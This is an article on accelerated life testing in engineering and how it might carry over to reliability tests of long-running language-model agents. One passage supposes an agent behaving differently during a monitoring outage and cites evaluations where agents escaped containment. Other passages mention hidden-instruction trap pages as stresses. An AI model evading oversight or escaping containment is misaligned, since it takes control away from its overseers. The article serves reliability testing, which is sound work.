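The Coffin-Manson law covers damage from repeated heating and cooling. Each time someone switches a device on and off, its materials expand and shrink, and the repeated strain eventually cracks the solder joints. Engineers first used the law for parts in the hot section of jet engines. The exponent b, which describes how sharply a larger temperature swing shortens a part's life, is about 2 for some metals and about 5 for the plastic around a computer chip.

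Suppose a device normally warms and cools by 40 degrees once a day, and the test chamber swings by 120 degrees once an hour. A thousand test cycles take about six weeks. With an exponent of 2, each test cycle does as much damage as 9 normal ones, so the test represents about 25 years of use. With an exponent of 5, each does as much damage as 243 normal ones, and the test represents about 665 years. The simple formula also ignores that small swings may do no damage, that the highest temperature can matter as well as the size of the swing, and that fast cycles can heat the material.

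### Conditions for a valid acceleration factor

The figure of 665 years isn't credible, even though the arithmetic is correct. An acceleration factor is reliable only if the units fail by the same mechanism in the test as in normal use, the engineer knows the form of the law for that mechanism, and the constant comes from data on this product or very similar ones.

The form of the law can matter as much as the constant. Escobar and Meeker discuss a fatigue test meant to estimate how many compressions it would take for 10% of a type of spring to fail. For springs compressed by half a millimeter, the estimate was 900 million if life depended on the logarithm of the compression distance, as engineers usually assume, but 84 million if it depended on the distance itself. The test data favored the logarithm but couldn't rule out the alternative, so the engineers relied on their experience with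 similar materials to choose.

More test data often don't settle such a question, because the two versions differ most at low stress, where few units fail. According to Escobar and Meeker, the data typically give no useful sign that a model is wrong near normal conditions. They therefore want the model justified by physics or chemistry where possible, and otherwise by long experience with the same mechanism. They also suggest changing the uncertain assumptions one at a time to see how much the prediction changes.

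They cite R. A. Evans, who argued in 1977 that needing a quick answer doesn't justify an accelerated test, even when no other method is available. In 1991 he accepted acceleration factors of about 10 but dismissed much larger ones as "figments of the imagination and lots of correct but irrelevant arithmetic". This seems too strict as a general rule, since a well-understood reaction may support a factor of 78. For a mechanism that nobody has studied, assuming even 10 is generous, and the tester of the shop's agent needs 10.4. Standards for drugs and lamps limit how far a company can extrapolate, even when the formula gives a longer lifetime.

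### How a hot test can hide the failure that matters

The requirement about mechanisms is the hardest to check, because a second mechanism may cause very few failures during the test. Suppose the chip's wiring can break down, with an activation energy of 1.0 eV, or a bond inside it can loosen, with an activation energy of 0.3 eV. At 125 °C the median time to a wiring failure is 2,000 hours, and the median time to a bond failure would be 10,000 hours if the wiring lasted that long.

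The engineers see the chips fail from bad wiring at around 2,000 hours. They measure the activation energy correctly, multiply the 2,000 hours by 501, and predict a median life of a million hours, or 114 years. But heat speeds up the loosening of the bond by a factor of only 6.5. In normal use, half the bonds fail within 65,000 hours, so the chip lasts about 7 years.

The last column of the next table shows how often the bond would be the cause, if both kinds of failure have a Weibull shape of 3:

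| Temperature | Median life of wiring | Median life of bond | Share of failures due to the bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 °C | 2,000 hours | 10,000 hours | 0.8% |
| 105 °C | 9,300 hours | 15,900 hours | 17% |
| 85 °C | 5.9 years | 3.0 years | 88% |
| 55 °C | 114 years | 7.4 years | 99.97% |

If 30 chips run at 125 °C until all have failed, there is a 79% chance that none fails at the bond. In that case, an engineer who opens every failed chip to look for the cause finds only bad wiring. At 105 °C the bond causes one failure in six, but it takes about a year for half the chips to fail. A plot of life against temperature wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the bond shortens the median life at 105 °C by only 6%.

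The engineers measured everything correctly but mistakenly applied the factor for wiring to the whole chip. Their prediction of 114 years would be sound for the wiring alone.

In *Pitfalls of accelerated testing*, Meeker and Escobar (1998) warned that predictions from such tests raise serious concerns because they always extrapolate. Meeker later listed accelerated life tests of whole systems among the pitfalls. A system usually has more failure mechanisms than a single part, and each may respond differently to the same stress. It is safer to list the possible mechanisms first and test each with a stress that accelerates it. When a unit fails through one mechanism, the analysis of every other mechanism treats it as having survived until then. This approach keeps the acceleration factors separate, but it helps only with mechanisms that someone has thought of.

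### Failures that appear only under high stress

Too much stress can also create failures that would never occur in normal use. This problem is easier to notice, because the extra failures happen during the test. Escobar and Meeker describe a test of electromagnet insulation at five voltage levels. At the four lower levels, life followed the inverse power law fairly well, but at the highest it didn't. The insulation engineers suspected that heat had built up in the samples, which didn't matter at lower voltages. Escobar and Meeker left the highest level out of their analysis.

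Extra failures at high stress can make the prediction too optimistic, even though they shorten the product's life in the test. Suppose a product lasts 1,600 hours at twice its normal stress and should last 100 hours at four times its normal stress. Doubling the stress then divides life by 16, which gives 25,600 hours in normal use. If a new failure at the highest stress cuts the 100 hours to 50, doubling the stress seems to divide life by 32, so the engineer predicts 51,200 hours, twice the true figure.

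A test of light-emitting diodes (LEDs) had a similar problem. The engineers defined failure as a drop to 60% of the initial light output. No LED dimmed that much during the test, so they extended each one's fading curve to estimate when it would. At the harshest setting, 130 °C and 40 milliamperes, a new kind of failure appeared, and including those results produced physically impossible lifetime estimates for normal use. In a related analysis, the engineers added a term for the combined effect of heat and current because it improved the fit at the highest stresses. The model then predicted that the LEDs would fail sooner in normal use than in the test. Escobar and Meeker conclude that simple models of the right form generally work better than elaborate ones.

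### The compressor failures of the 1980s

Engineers often tell the story of General Electric's rotary refrigerator compressor as a warning about accelerated tests. According to *Cold Competition* (Magaziner and Patinkin, 1989), the design was attractive because General Electric could make it more cheaply than a Japanese rival's compressor, but its parts had to be more precise than those of any product ever mass-produced.

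Woo and O'Neal (2006), in *Reliability Design of the Newly Designed Reciprocating Compressor for a Refrigerator*, date the failures to 1987, when rotary compressors locked up and General Electric and Matsushita had to issue massive recalls. Oil sludge blocked the capillary tube, a thin pipe that lowers the refrigerant's pressure, and the refrigerators cooled less and less well. Woo and O'Neal stress the importance of reproducing this blockage during development.

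In a textbook chapter, Priest and Sanchez tell what seems to be the same story without naming the manufacturer. The company had never made the powder-metal parts that the new compressor needed, no refrigerator had ever used a rotary compressor, and the company wanted the compressor as soon as possible. Priest and Sanchez credit a 1983 Wall Street Journal article, which can't have covered recalls in 1987, so either the date is wrong or the story concerns an earlier case.

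Retellings often give exact figures for compressors tested, compressors replaced and cost. Woo and O'Neal give none of these, so they are best left out unless they come with a source from the time. The case still illustrates two weaknesses that an acceleration factor can't fix. A design with no predecessors has no field record to check the factor against. And testing a compressor without a capillary tube can't show whether it will block one, however hot or long the test is.

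Woo and O'Neal's own test, of a different type of compressor, included the whole cooling circuit. They wanted to reproduce a failure that customers had reported, in which a thin metal flap that lets gas into the compressor cracked and broke. They raised the pressure difference across the compressor from 13 to 30 kilograms per square centimeter and its temperature from 90 °C to 120 °C. The inverse power law with an exponent of 2 gives a factor of 5.3 for the pressure, and the Arrhenius law with 0.56 eV gives 3.9 for the temperature. Their product is 20.9, which is the combined factor provided that neither stress changes the effect of the other.

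One of the 20 compressors failed after 8,687 cycles, and its flap had broken in the same place and in much the same shape as the flaps from customers' refrigerators. This is good evidence that the test sped up the right failure, but it doesn't confirm the acceleration factor. Woo and O'Neal assumed the exponent of 2, and an exponent of 3 would have raised the combined factor to 48.

Their curves for test failures and field failures provide a rough check on the calculated factor of 20.9. If both curves are in cycles, compressors in the field lasted about 12 times as long as those in the test at the point where 1% had failed, and about 33 times as long at the point where 63% had failed. The calculated factor is between the two, but the ratio should have been the same at both points. With so few failures in the test, the mismatch could be due to chance.

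A redesign can make the factor out of date. Woo and O'Neal changed the flap and the plate it strikes, then tested 30 more compressors. Three failed by 17,000 cycles because of a scratched crankshaft. After a second change, none failed in 29,000 cycles. Woo and O'Neal calculated that it would now take 12.9 years for 1% of compressors to fail, compared with 1.5 years for the original design, at a confidence of about 60%. They still used the factor of 20.9 and the Weibull shape from the first test, even though the part that failed in the second test was the crankshaft, which may respond to heat and pressure quite differently from the flap.

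### Tests that only look for weak points

The scratched crankshaft was a useful discovery whatever the acceleration factor. Engineers run qualitative tests only to make discoveries like this, by shaking a product or cycling its temperature far beyond normal use. One such test is the highly accelerated life test, or HALT, which doesn't measure a lifetime despite its name. After each failure, the engineers investigate the cause and whether the same failure could happen to a customer.

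HALT therefore needs no life-stress law. The units don't have to fail at a realistic rate, and it doesn't matter if vibration speeds up failure from one weakness a thousand times and from another ten times. But engineers do need to understand each failure well enough to decide whether it is worth fixing. The National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015), on the reliability of US defense systems, describes the usual setting for this work, a cycle in which engineers test, analyze, fix and retest while they can still change the design.

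Meeker counts any attempt to predict a product's life from a passed HALT as a pitfall. After the fixes, the company sells a different product from the one that failed, and nobody has measured how the new product's failures depend on the stress. A HALT without failures is even harder to interpret, because the product may be strong or the engineers may have chosen a stress that doesn't affect its weak point.

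Some engineers have proposed using highly accelerated tests to prove reliability. *A Statistical Perspective on Highly Accelerated Testing* describes the extreme version, in which very few units, often made before regular production starts, run at a single high stress. A test at one stress level can't show how a product's life depends on stress, so the engineer has to take the acceleration factor from another source.

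Suppose three units survive 100 hours at 125 °C, and the engineer assumes an activation energy of 1.0 eV. The test then seems to cover 50,000 hours at 55 °C, or 5.7 years. If the activation energy is really 0.7 eV, it covers less than 11 months. Even with the correct activation energy, three survivors show only, at 95% confidence, that at least 37% of units last that long.

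## Finding a failure mechanism in a long-running agent

Each acceleration factor applies to one failure mechanism, so before testers can work out a factor for an agent, they have to identify what ages as it runs. Since the model's weights stay the same, the candidates are the text in the context window, the stored notes, the files the agent has edited and the outside world it has acted on.

A tester can save an agent's state and make exact copies of it, which an engineer can't do with a half-worn bearing. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) froze agents mid-task, together with the data they were working on, and let other models continue from there. To check the method on one benchmark, they restored each of 200 states five times and ran the same scripted actions each time. Every copy ended in the same state as the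 original. In a real shop, a tester could copy the database but not the customers or the emails they have already received.

A tester who saves an agent's state at hour 48 can run a hundred copies of the agent from that state for another hour and measure how often they fail, which gives the hazard at hour 48. To predict the hazard at hour 400, the tester must also know how the state will change by then and which changes make failure more likely.

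### Four ways an agent's memory gets worse

The most detailed evidence concerns memory. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* introduces AgingBench, a set of artificial histories in which an assistant talks with the same user over 50 to 200 sessions. The histories cover six settings, including research, software and household planning. In the main experiments, the researchers planted facts in the first eight sessions, then added similar facts about other people, changes to some of the user's details, and a lot of ordinary conversation. They questioned the assistant at ten points between sessions 8 and 50, and a program compared its replies with the known answers.

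They tested ten memory systems and distinguished four mechanisms:

| Mechanism | How AgingBench measures it | What it could look like in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | Share of facts no longer in memory at session 50 | A summary omits the rule about billing records |
| Interference | Fall in accuracy on facts that are still in memory | A search for one supplier's address finds another's |
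| Revision | Share of changed facts for which the agent gives another version than the current one | The agent uses an expired discount code |
| Maintenance | Extra facts lost after a different model takes over the memory at session 30 | The new model deletes notes that the old one had kept |

Which mechanism matters most depends on the memory system. In a self-managed memory, the model adds, rewrites and deletes its own notes after every session. Plain retrieval keeps every conversation word for word and searches it for passages that resemble the question. A consolidating memory keeps the latest session in full and folds the older ones into a summary. The table compares the weaker gpt-4o-mini with the stronger gpt-6-luna (lower is better):

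| Memory system | Loss | gpt-4o-mini | gpt-6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-managed | Compression | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| Self-managed | Revision | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Plain retrieval | Interference | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Plain retrieval | Revision | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Consolidating | Compression | 0.88 | 0.97 |

The researchers conclude that a stronger model fixes failures only in the stages it performs. In a self-managed memory, the model selects what to keep, so a better model keeps more. In plain retrieval, the model reads only what the search returns, so even a better one can't use a passage the search missed. But the two identical values of 0.37 are partly a coincidence. With Claude Haiku 5.5 the interference loss was 0.29, and with gpt-5-nano accuracy fell by 0.52.

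The same fact can disappear in different ways. In session 4 of one history, the user mentions a favorite cosmetics brand. Gpt-6-luna, which rewrote a single summary after every session, moved the brand from 40% of the way down the summary at session 8 to 93% at session 30. The harness cut summaries that were too long from the end, and by session 35 the brand was gone. Extending the trend between those two positions in a straight line puts the brand at the end of the summary at session 33, so a tester who had recorded them could have predicted the loss, as the Army could have with the Patriot's clock.

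GPT-4o-mini kept separate notes on the same history. The number of notes grew steadily to 71 by session 20, with no sign of the coming loss, but a single update after session 24 deleted 86 notes and left 5.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its cause

A wrong answer is only a symptom. To find the stage that caused it, the AgingBench researchers replaced parts of the memory with perfect ones and asked the same question again:

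| Condition | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Normal | Whatever the memory system stored and found |
| Perfect search | The stored items that contain the right answer or a competing one |
| Perfect storage and search | The original passages that contain the right answer or a competing one |

The model still has to work out which answer is right. If perfect search corrects the reply, the fault was in the search. If only the original passages correct it, the memory system failed to store the fact in a usable form. If the reply is wrong even with the original passages, the model can't use the evidence.

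In one history, the researchers asked which bank worked with the user's budgeting app. Six of seven memory systems named the bank that worked with another person's app. Perfect search corrected three of them, so their own search was at fault. The other three needed the original passages because their notes were inadequate. One of these had stored the wrong bank in a note that began with "It", without recording which app "it" was.

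This method is the closest an agent tester can come to opening a failed chip. The researchers say the result indicates the likely stage but does not divide the causes exactly. The method also requires a known right answer. The shop agent's tester can find one in the full session log for facts such as a discount code, but not for questions of judgment, such as whether a repair was the best one.

Without this kind of diagnosis, a decline can have many explanations. OpenAI saw models forget instructions on long runs, which could come from a poor summary, a crowded context or something else. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026) cites a study in which performance dropped by an average of 39% when users revealed a task bit by bit. That study attributed the drop to models answering too early and relying too much on earlier turns. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026)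 found that failures in long runs mostly started with errors of reasoning and planning, not with the most common mistakes.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Wear often speeds itself up. For example, a scratch in a bearing produces metal dust, which causes more scratches. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) found a similar effect in language models, called self-conditioning, in which a model makes more mistakes once its context contains its own earlier mistakes.

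The researchers gave the model a very simple task. The prompt listed words, each with a number, and on every turn the model received one word and added its number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old error couldn't make a new answer wrong just by carrying over.

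Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect at turn 100 if the history contained no errors, but their accuracy also fell as errors increased. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will continue a text full of errors with another error. Context length also lowers performance separately from errors, and *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) lists studies in which performance fell as the context grew, in one case even when the added text was blank.

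The Qwen3 models did not self-condition when they reasoned at length before each answer ("thinking" mode). Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their training rewards getting the task right, or because their earlier reasoning was removed from the context. Asking models to check their previous answers did not reliably help. Showing a model only the most recent turns did help, because the task needs only the latest total. The shop's agent would lose the rule about billing records if it saw only recent turns.

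It is uncertain how much self-conditioning matters in real work. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs from three agent benchmarks and estimated that 20%, 48% and 33% of the failures looked like self-conditioning, but they warn that judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective. They also say their results describe current models and could change with training.

Errors can also return through the lessons an agent saves. Suppose the shop's agent saves the rule that restarting the payment service fixes a slow checkout page. The page would have recovered by itself, but the agent restarts the service every time, so its records seem to confirm the rule. If someone deletes the rule, the agent may derive it again from those records. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this error reproduction and reports associations between older rules and later ones, which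 fit the idea but don't prove it.

### What an acceleration factor would still need

These mechanisms are real candidates for the part that wear plays in a bearing. They still fall well short of what an engineer has when heating a chip:

| Needed for an acceleration factor | Heated chip | Long-running agent |
|---|---|---|
| A dose | Temperature and hours | Errors, notes and outdated facts, all countable, but no common scale for their harm |
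| A law from dose to failure | Arrhenius law | Curves fitted to particular tests |
| A constant that carries over | Activation energy, measured on the same or very similar products | Effects that can vanish or reverse with a new model |
| An explanation of the law | Chemistry of reaction rates | No theory of how a given state produces a given choice |

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, a constant chance of failure per step described success better than the alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. That formula relates success to the length of the task but doesn't identify what in the agent's state causes the failures. Pan and colleagues cite a survival analysis of conversations in which an abrupt shift in meaning sharply raised the hazard of an inconsistent answer. This is closer to what a tester needs, because such shifts can be measured during the run. However, it is still a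 statistical pattern from conversations in which users put the model under adversarial pressure. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) lists developing a verifiable model of how errors accumulate in long-running agents among the most challenging tasks for the coming years.

A constant measured on one model may be useless for the next. Moving from gpt-4o-mini to gpt-6-luna cut the loss of facts from a self-managed memory by a factor of eight, and turning on thinking removed self-conditioning in Qwen3. An effect can even change direction between models, in which case no single acceleration factor could describe both. Wang and colleagues tested ExpeL, a method that stores rules from past runs, on simulated household tasks. Llama-4-Scout's success rate fell from 29% with a basic agent that kept no such rules to 7% with ExpeL, while Gemma-4-31B's rose from 73% to 97%.

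The lack of an explanation is the deepest problem, because a tester can read every word of an agent's state and still not know what it will do next. Pakhomov and colleagues took 319 states in which an agent had saved a wrong value, and added the correct value to the agent's record without changing the saved one. This helped or hurt depending on how they added it. When they added it as a truthful note about the mistake, the agent that took over got 66% of the next few values right, compared with 51% after a note with no content. When they rewrote the record as if the first agent had saved the correct value all along, the next agent got 44% right, compared with 50% with the original record.

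Pakhomov and colleagues also varied the world while keeping the record the same. After an agent changed a database, they gave its successor a message saying that the change had succeeded or failed. When the change was missing from the database, the success message lowered the share of completed tasks from 45% to 28%. When the change was present, it raised the share from 38% to 49%. The harm therefore depends on whether the record matches the world, so counting the errors in the record doesn't measure the dose. Because they chose these states, their figures don't show how often such mismatches occur in ordinary use.

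### Failures that wait for an event

Some failures are triggered by a chance event and don't build up over time. Suppose the software that monitors the shop's agent goes down for an hour, on average once every 300 hours, giving the agent its first chance to act unobserved. About 15% of 48-hour runs would include such an outage, compared with 81% of 500-hour runs. The longer run is riskier only because it contains more opportunities. Filling the agent's memory with three weeks of notes before a 48-hour test would leave the chance of an outage at 15%. If the agent behaves differently when nobody is watching, even 500 monitored hours would provide no data on that behavior.

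Pan and colleagues mention cyber evaluations in which agents got past their containment and affected real systems while the usual safeguards were reduced or switched off. In each case the agent had an opening, and an agent can come across one as early as the first hour of a run or as late as the four-hundredth.

The tester can check whether age matters by triggering the event in fresh copies and in copies that have run for two days, as in the soak test, and comparing how often each group fails. If both groups fail equally often, age makes no difference up to hour 48, and the tester can study the event with fresh copies alone.

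Many serious failures probably need both a history and an event. Suppose a summary drops the rule about billing records at hour 200, and the agent always takes the quickest repair once it has lost the rule. Error reports whose quickest repair would change those records arrive about once every 100 hours. The agent is then safe for the first 200 hours, but has a 95% chance of violating the rule by hour 500. The tester has to give such a report to an agent that has already lost the rule, because neither condition causes the failure alone.

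AgingBench makes a similar distinction. It classes compression and interference as results of accumulation, and revision and maintenance as results of events. The boundary isn't sharp, though. Each change to a discount code is an event, but the old codes pile up in memory, and the harm may come from their number.

### The strongest case for an accelerated test

Outdated facts are the best candidate for a real acceleration factor. In a separate AgingBench experiment, the researchers varied how many times a fact had changed and asked gpt-6-luna for the current version at session 200. Each search in plain retrieval returned ten passages. If the search can't tell old versions from new ones, it in effect picks ten at random, and the chance that the current one is among them is 10 divided by the number of versions:

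| Versions of the fact | Correct with plain retrieval | 10 divided by versions, at most 100% | Correct with the full history in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 97% | 100% | 94% |
| 10 | 96% | 100% | 97% |
| 20 | 53% | 50% | 94% |
| 30 | 32% | 33% | 83% |

Here the dose is a count, the law follows from how the software works, and the law's constant is a harness setting that stays at ten when the company changes the model. Suppose the shop issues a new discount code every 10 hours and the agent uses plain retrieval. In a normal 48-hour test, the agent would see five codes and nearly always find the current one. By hour 500 there would be 50 codes, and it would find the right one about 20% of the time. If the tester issues a new code every 58 minutes instead, all 50 fit into 48 hours, which gives the acceleration factor of 10.4 that the tester needs.

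Like the washing machine bearing test, this test assumes that only the number of codes matters, not the time between them. AgingBench similarly compresses its histories by packing the competing content of 200 sessions into 50. The tester can also verify the mechanism directly by checking whether each failed search returned only old codes.

The evidence for the law is thin, since only the results for 20 and 30 versions test it. If the law holds, a third test with 40 versions should give about 25%. The histories are also synthetic, and the researchers say they still need to be compared with deployments that last for weeks. AgingBench consists mostly of direct questions. When the researchers gave the assistant a task that depended on the remembered fact, accuracy was lower from the earliest sessions, and the assistant asked the user for the missing information in only a minority of its wrong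 replies. The share of wrong answers therefore can't be read directly as the share of failed runs.

The law also applies to only one kind of harness. With the full history in its context, the same model still gave the current version 83% of the time after 30 versions. A developer who understands the fault this well would sensibly make the search return the newest code first, and the factor of 10.4 would then no longer apply to the shop.

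Even before the repair, the factor would apply only to failures caused by outdated facts. For other failures, such as a sudden deletion of notes, a bad plan or an hour without monitoring, the 48-hour test still counts as 48 hours.

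## Choosing a stress for a language-model agent

Issuing discount codes faster is a mild form of acceleration, because the shop issues codes anyway and the tester changes only the pace. Most other ways to make an agent fail sooner also change the conditions it works under. Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, sorted the options for AI software in general:

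| Kind of acceleration | What the tester changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use rate | Amount of use per day | Driving a self-driving car 200 miles a day instead of 20 |
| Input data | Difficulty of the input | Showing identical twins to a face recognition system |
| Operating environment | Conditions around the system | Situations that its training data didn't cover |
| Error injection | Faults inside the system | Planting faults in a neural network built for cars |

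They doubted that a tester could speed up aging itself, because software usually doesn't age. That doubt is reasonable for a program that handles each photo separately, but not for the leaking web server or for an agent that carries its notes from one day to the next.

Only the use rate has an obvious conversion to normal use, as with the washing machine. Results from a test on twins are harder to convert. Suppose a face recognition system at an airport confuses twins in one comparison out of 10 and strangers in one out of 100,000. If one comparison in 1,000 involves twins, a test with only twins produces about 900 times as many errors as normal use. If one in 10,000 does, the factor is 5,000. The factor depends on how often twins turn up at the airport, which the test can't measure. Hong and colleagues say that the key step is to model the acceleration factor and link the results to normal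 use, and that this needs more work.

Pan and colleagues extend the list to agents. Their stresses include trap content (such as a web page with hidden instructions), corrupted memory, targets the agent has no permission to touch, and tools that crash, leave something out or return a wrong value. They give no acceleration factor for any of these.

### An image classifier under attack

Their laboratory example of an accelerated test is an image-classifier experiment by Faddi, da Mata and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative assessment of machine learning reliability and resilience*. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025), which introduces a public collection of reliability data, describes the steps. The researchers trained the classifier on 50,000 small color pictures until it was around 70% accurate. They then altered other pictures with two standard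 attack methods, which add noise calculated to mislead a classifier, and varied the strength of the noise at random within a set range. They mixed the altered pictures with clean ones, counted the classifier's mistakes, retrained it on the mixture and repeated the cycle about 30 times. Accuracy dropped at first, then recovered and improved.

One of their models predicts how many mistakes the testers will have found by round t. In a simplified form it is

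m(t) = N × [1 - (1 - h1)^g1 × (1 - h2)^g2 × ... × (1 - ht)^gt]

N is the number of mistakes that endless testing would find. For each round, h is the baseline chance that an undiscovered mistake is found, and g depends on conditions such as the type of attack and the strength of the noise. If g is 2, one round finds as much as two rounds with the same h and a g of 1. Models that included these conditions tracked the mistakes better than models that did not.

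In this formula, g works like an acceleration factor, but it compares one round of attacks with another. Neither of the later accounts of the experiment mentions a factor that converts a round into a period of ordinary use. It is also unclear what would count as the classifier's lifetime. The "failure time" the researchers recorded was the position of the misclassified picture in the sequence, and a classifier that judges each picture separately does not age between picture 1 and picture 5,000. They also retrained the classifier after every round, so they tested a different one each time. The experiment is closer to a test-and-fix cycle than to a prediction of lifetime.

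### Skipping the waits and adding events

The simplest way to speed up a test of the shop's agent is to skip its idle time with a simulated clock. Suppose the agent handles 40 error reports a day and each takes nine minutes. It then works six hours a day, so skipping the other 18 makes the test four times faster. Every failure that depends on the amount of work done appears sooner. But the simulated clock can also remove failures that happen during the wait, such as giving up too early, as Maldaner and colleagues' monitoring tasks showed.

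The tester can't reach the necessary factor of 10.4 by sending error reports faster still. The agent handles 160 reports a day when it works without a break, but fitting 500 hours' worth of reports into 48 hours would mean sending about 417 a day. After two and a half hours, the backlog would be long enough that a new report would wait four hours for its repair, which counts as a failure under the company's written claim. Every copy would fail on the first morning, for a reason that would never occur at 40 reports a day.

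Other events take the agent hardly any time, such as a new discount code, a supplier's change of address or a new customer with a familiar name. The tester can issue these as fast as the mechanism allows. AgingBench already has settings for the number of changed and similar facts in a history. If the shop would have 50 discount codes by hour 500, a test that ends with 50 codes only reaches that state sooner. A test with 500 codes puts the agent in a state it would never reach in those 500 hours. Failures there may still be worth fixing, but the tester can't count them against the 500-hour claim.

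The mix of events also has to stay realistic. If discount codes arrive ten times as fast as usual and error reports only four times as fast, the agent sees more code changes per repair than it would in the shop. This doesn't matter if the search returns old codes at random, but it could if the agent learns the current code by using it, because it has fewer chances to use each code before the next change.

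### A smaller context window

An instruction can disappear each time the harness compacts the record. Suppose each compaction has a 1% chance of dropping the rule about billing records, and the harness compacts once every 10 hours. About 4% of copies of the agent would lose the rule in a 48-hour test, which includes four compactions, and about 40% would lose it in a 500-hour test, which includes 50. A smaller context window fills sooner, so the harness compacts more often.

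The factor is the ratio of the space each window leaves for new work, after the instructions and the latest summary take up their share. Suppose the full window holds 200,000 tokens and the instructions and summary take up 20,000, leaving 180,000 for new work. Halving the window leaves 80,000, so the harness compacts 2.25 times as often. For a factor of 10.4, only about 17,000 tokens can remain for new work, which means a window of about 37,000.

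Besides causing more compactions, such a small window would make the agent fail at some jobs it can do in the shop. For example, a repair that requires reading a 30,000-token file would no longer fit. The window would also make some failures rarer. If a model performs worse when its context is long, a test that caps the context at 37,000 tokens would hide that weakness.

Even the effect on lost instructions is uncertain. Each summary in the small window covers about a tenth as much new work, which leaves more room for the billing rule, so the rule may survive more often. But it may disappear more often if the harness also shortens its summaries to suit the small window. The tester could compare windows of 200,000, 110,000 and 65,000 tokens, which give compaction rates of 1, 2 and 4 times normal. If the share of compactions that lose the rule stays the same, the tester has some basis for counting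 compactions instead of hours. Otherwise, the tester has to model how the share changes before converting the results.

### Faults in the agent's tools

Tools fail in normal use too. A request may time out, or a service may temporarily refuse calls because it has received too many (a "rate limit"). *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) injected faults like these into 20 short tasks, such as booking a flight or closing a support ticket. Two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, attempted the tasks in two kinds of harness. ReAct alternates between reasoning and calling tools, and Reflexion also has the model review its failures.

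With roughly one call in six failing, the ReAct agents recovered from 38 of 47 faults and the Reflexion agents from 35 of 52. A separate comparison tried one kind of fault at a time, with 80 runs for each:

| Fault | Runs that failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Timeouts only | 1 of 80 | 98.75% |
| Incomplete replies only | 2 of 80 | 97.5% |
| Mixture | 3 of 80 | 96.25% |
| Rate limits only | 5 of 80 | 93.75% |

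Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage, but the gap between the best and worst rows is only four runs and could be chance. The total effect of the faults is also hard to determine. In another analysis, injecting the mixture lowered success by 7.5 percentage points with ReAct and 10 with Reflexion. A 7.5-point fall to 96.25% would have to start above 100%, so the two results must come from different sets of runs.

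Some agents in the benchmark abandoned the task after hitting a rate limit instead of trying again, which is a specific weakness that a developer can repair. The results can't be used to calculate an acceleration factor, because tasks took only two to five tool calls on average, too few for any agent to age, and the study didn't compare the rate of injected faults with the rate in any real service.

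A tester who knows the shop's own fault rate can do better. Suppose one tool call in 1,000 fails in the shop, and the tester raises this to one in 100. Failures that need only one fault then happen ten times as often. If the agent needs about 20 calls to recover from a fault, the chance that another fault interrupts the recovery rises from 2% in the shop to 18% in the test. Failures that need two overlapping faults therefore happen about 90 times as often, and the tester has to count them separately. At the fault rate in *ReliabilityBench*, a second fault would arrive within 20 calls 98% of the time.

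Faults in a real service also tend to cluster, because an outage makes every call fail until someone fixes it. A test that spread the same number of faults evenly would miss failures that only a long outage causes. The acceleration factor would also apply only to the harness tested. Pan and colleagues cite fault injection experiments in which an agent's reliability depended on the software around the model as well as on the model.

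### Errors planted in the agent's own record

If errors in an agent's record lead to more errors, a tester can plant some instead of waiting for the agent to make them. Planted errors lowered accuracy in Sinha and colleagues' experiment, though not for Qwen3 in thinking mode.

A simulation of self-driving cars offers a way to measure the effect. As *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* describes, researchers made two object-detection modules miss objects in seven driving scenes of 20 seconds each. They recorded when a third module, which works out where the objects are, failed as well. Their model splits each module's error rate into two parts:

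error rate = the module's own errors + errors triggered by other modules

This model predicted the errors better than models that treated the modules as independent. For the shop's agent, the tester could plant 0, 5 or 20 errors in copies of the same saved record and count how many new errors follow. The copies without planted errors give the agent's own error rate, and the difference between the groups shows how many new errors each planted one triggers.

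The tester must then decide how many errors to plant, which is hard to estimate from a short test. Suppose the agent's notes contain five errors after 48 hours. If errors build up at a steady rate, there will be 52 by hour 500. But if the agent corrects half of its remaining errors every day, the number will level off at about seven. In that case, planting 52 errors would test the agent in far worse condition than it would ever reach in the company's use.

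Errors copied from the logs of earlier runs are better than invented ones, because an agent may notice and ignore a crude mistake that someone else wrote, while its own mistakes fit in with the rest of its notes. Pan and colleagues make a similar point about agent studies in general, which mostly use simulated tasks or invented faults. They say that field observations must confirm the mechanisms before such studies can support an estimated failure rate.

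### Pressure from a user

A customer who keeps insisting that a correct price is wrong may eventually get the agent to change it. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) treated this as a survival problem in *Time-To-Inconsistency*. They gave nine models 700 questions from 39 academic subjects. When a model's first answer was correct, they sent up to eight follow-up messages meant to change it, for example by citing experts or the majority, appealing to the model's sympathy, or being rude. The model failed at its first wrong answer and survived if it stayed correct through all eight messages. The data cover 36,951 turns.

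The model that best predicted these failures has the form

log T = μ + σe

T is the turn of the first wrong answer, μ depends on the features of the conversation, σ sets the spread, and e is random. If a feature changes μ by d, it multiplies the time to failure by exp(d). Li and colleagues call exp(d) an acceleration factor, but it is the inverse of the factor engineers use, so a value below 1 means the model fails sooner. For GPT-4o, abrupt changes from one message to the next had a factor of about 0.15, which an engineer would write as 1/0.15, or about 6.7.

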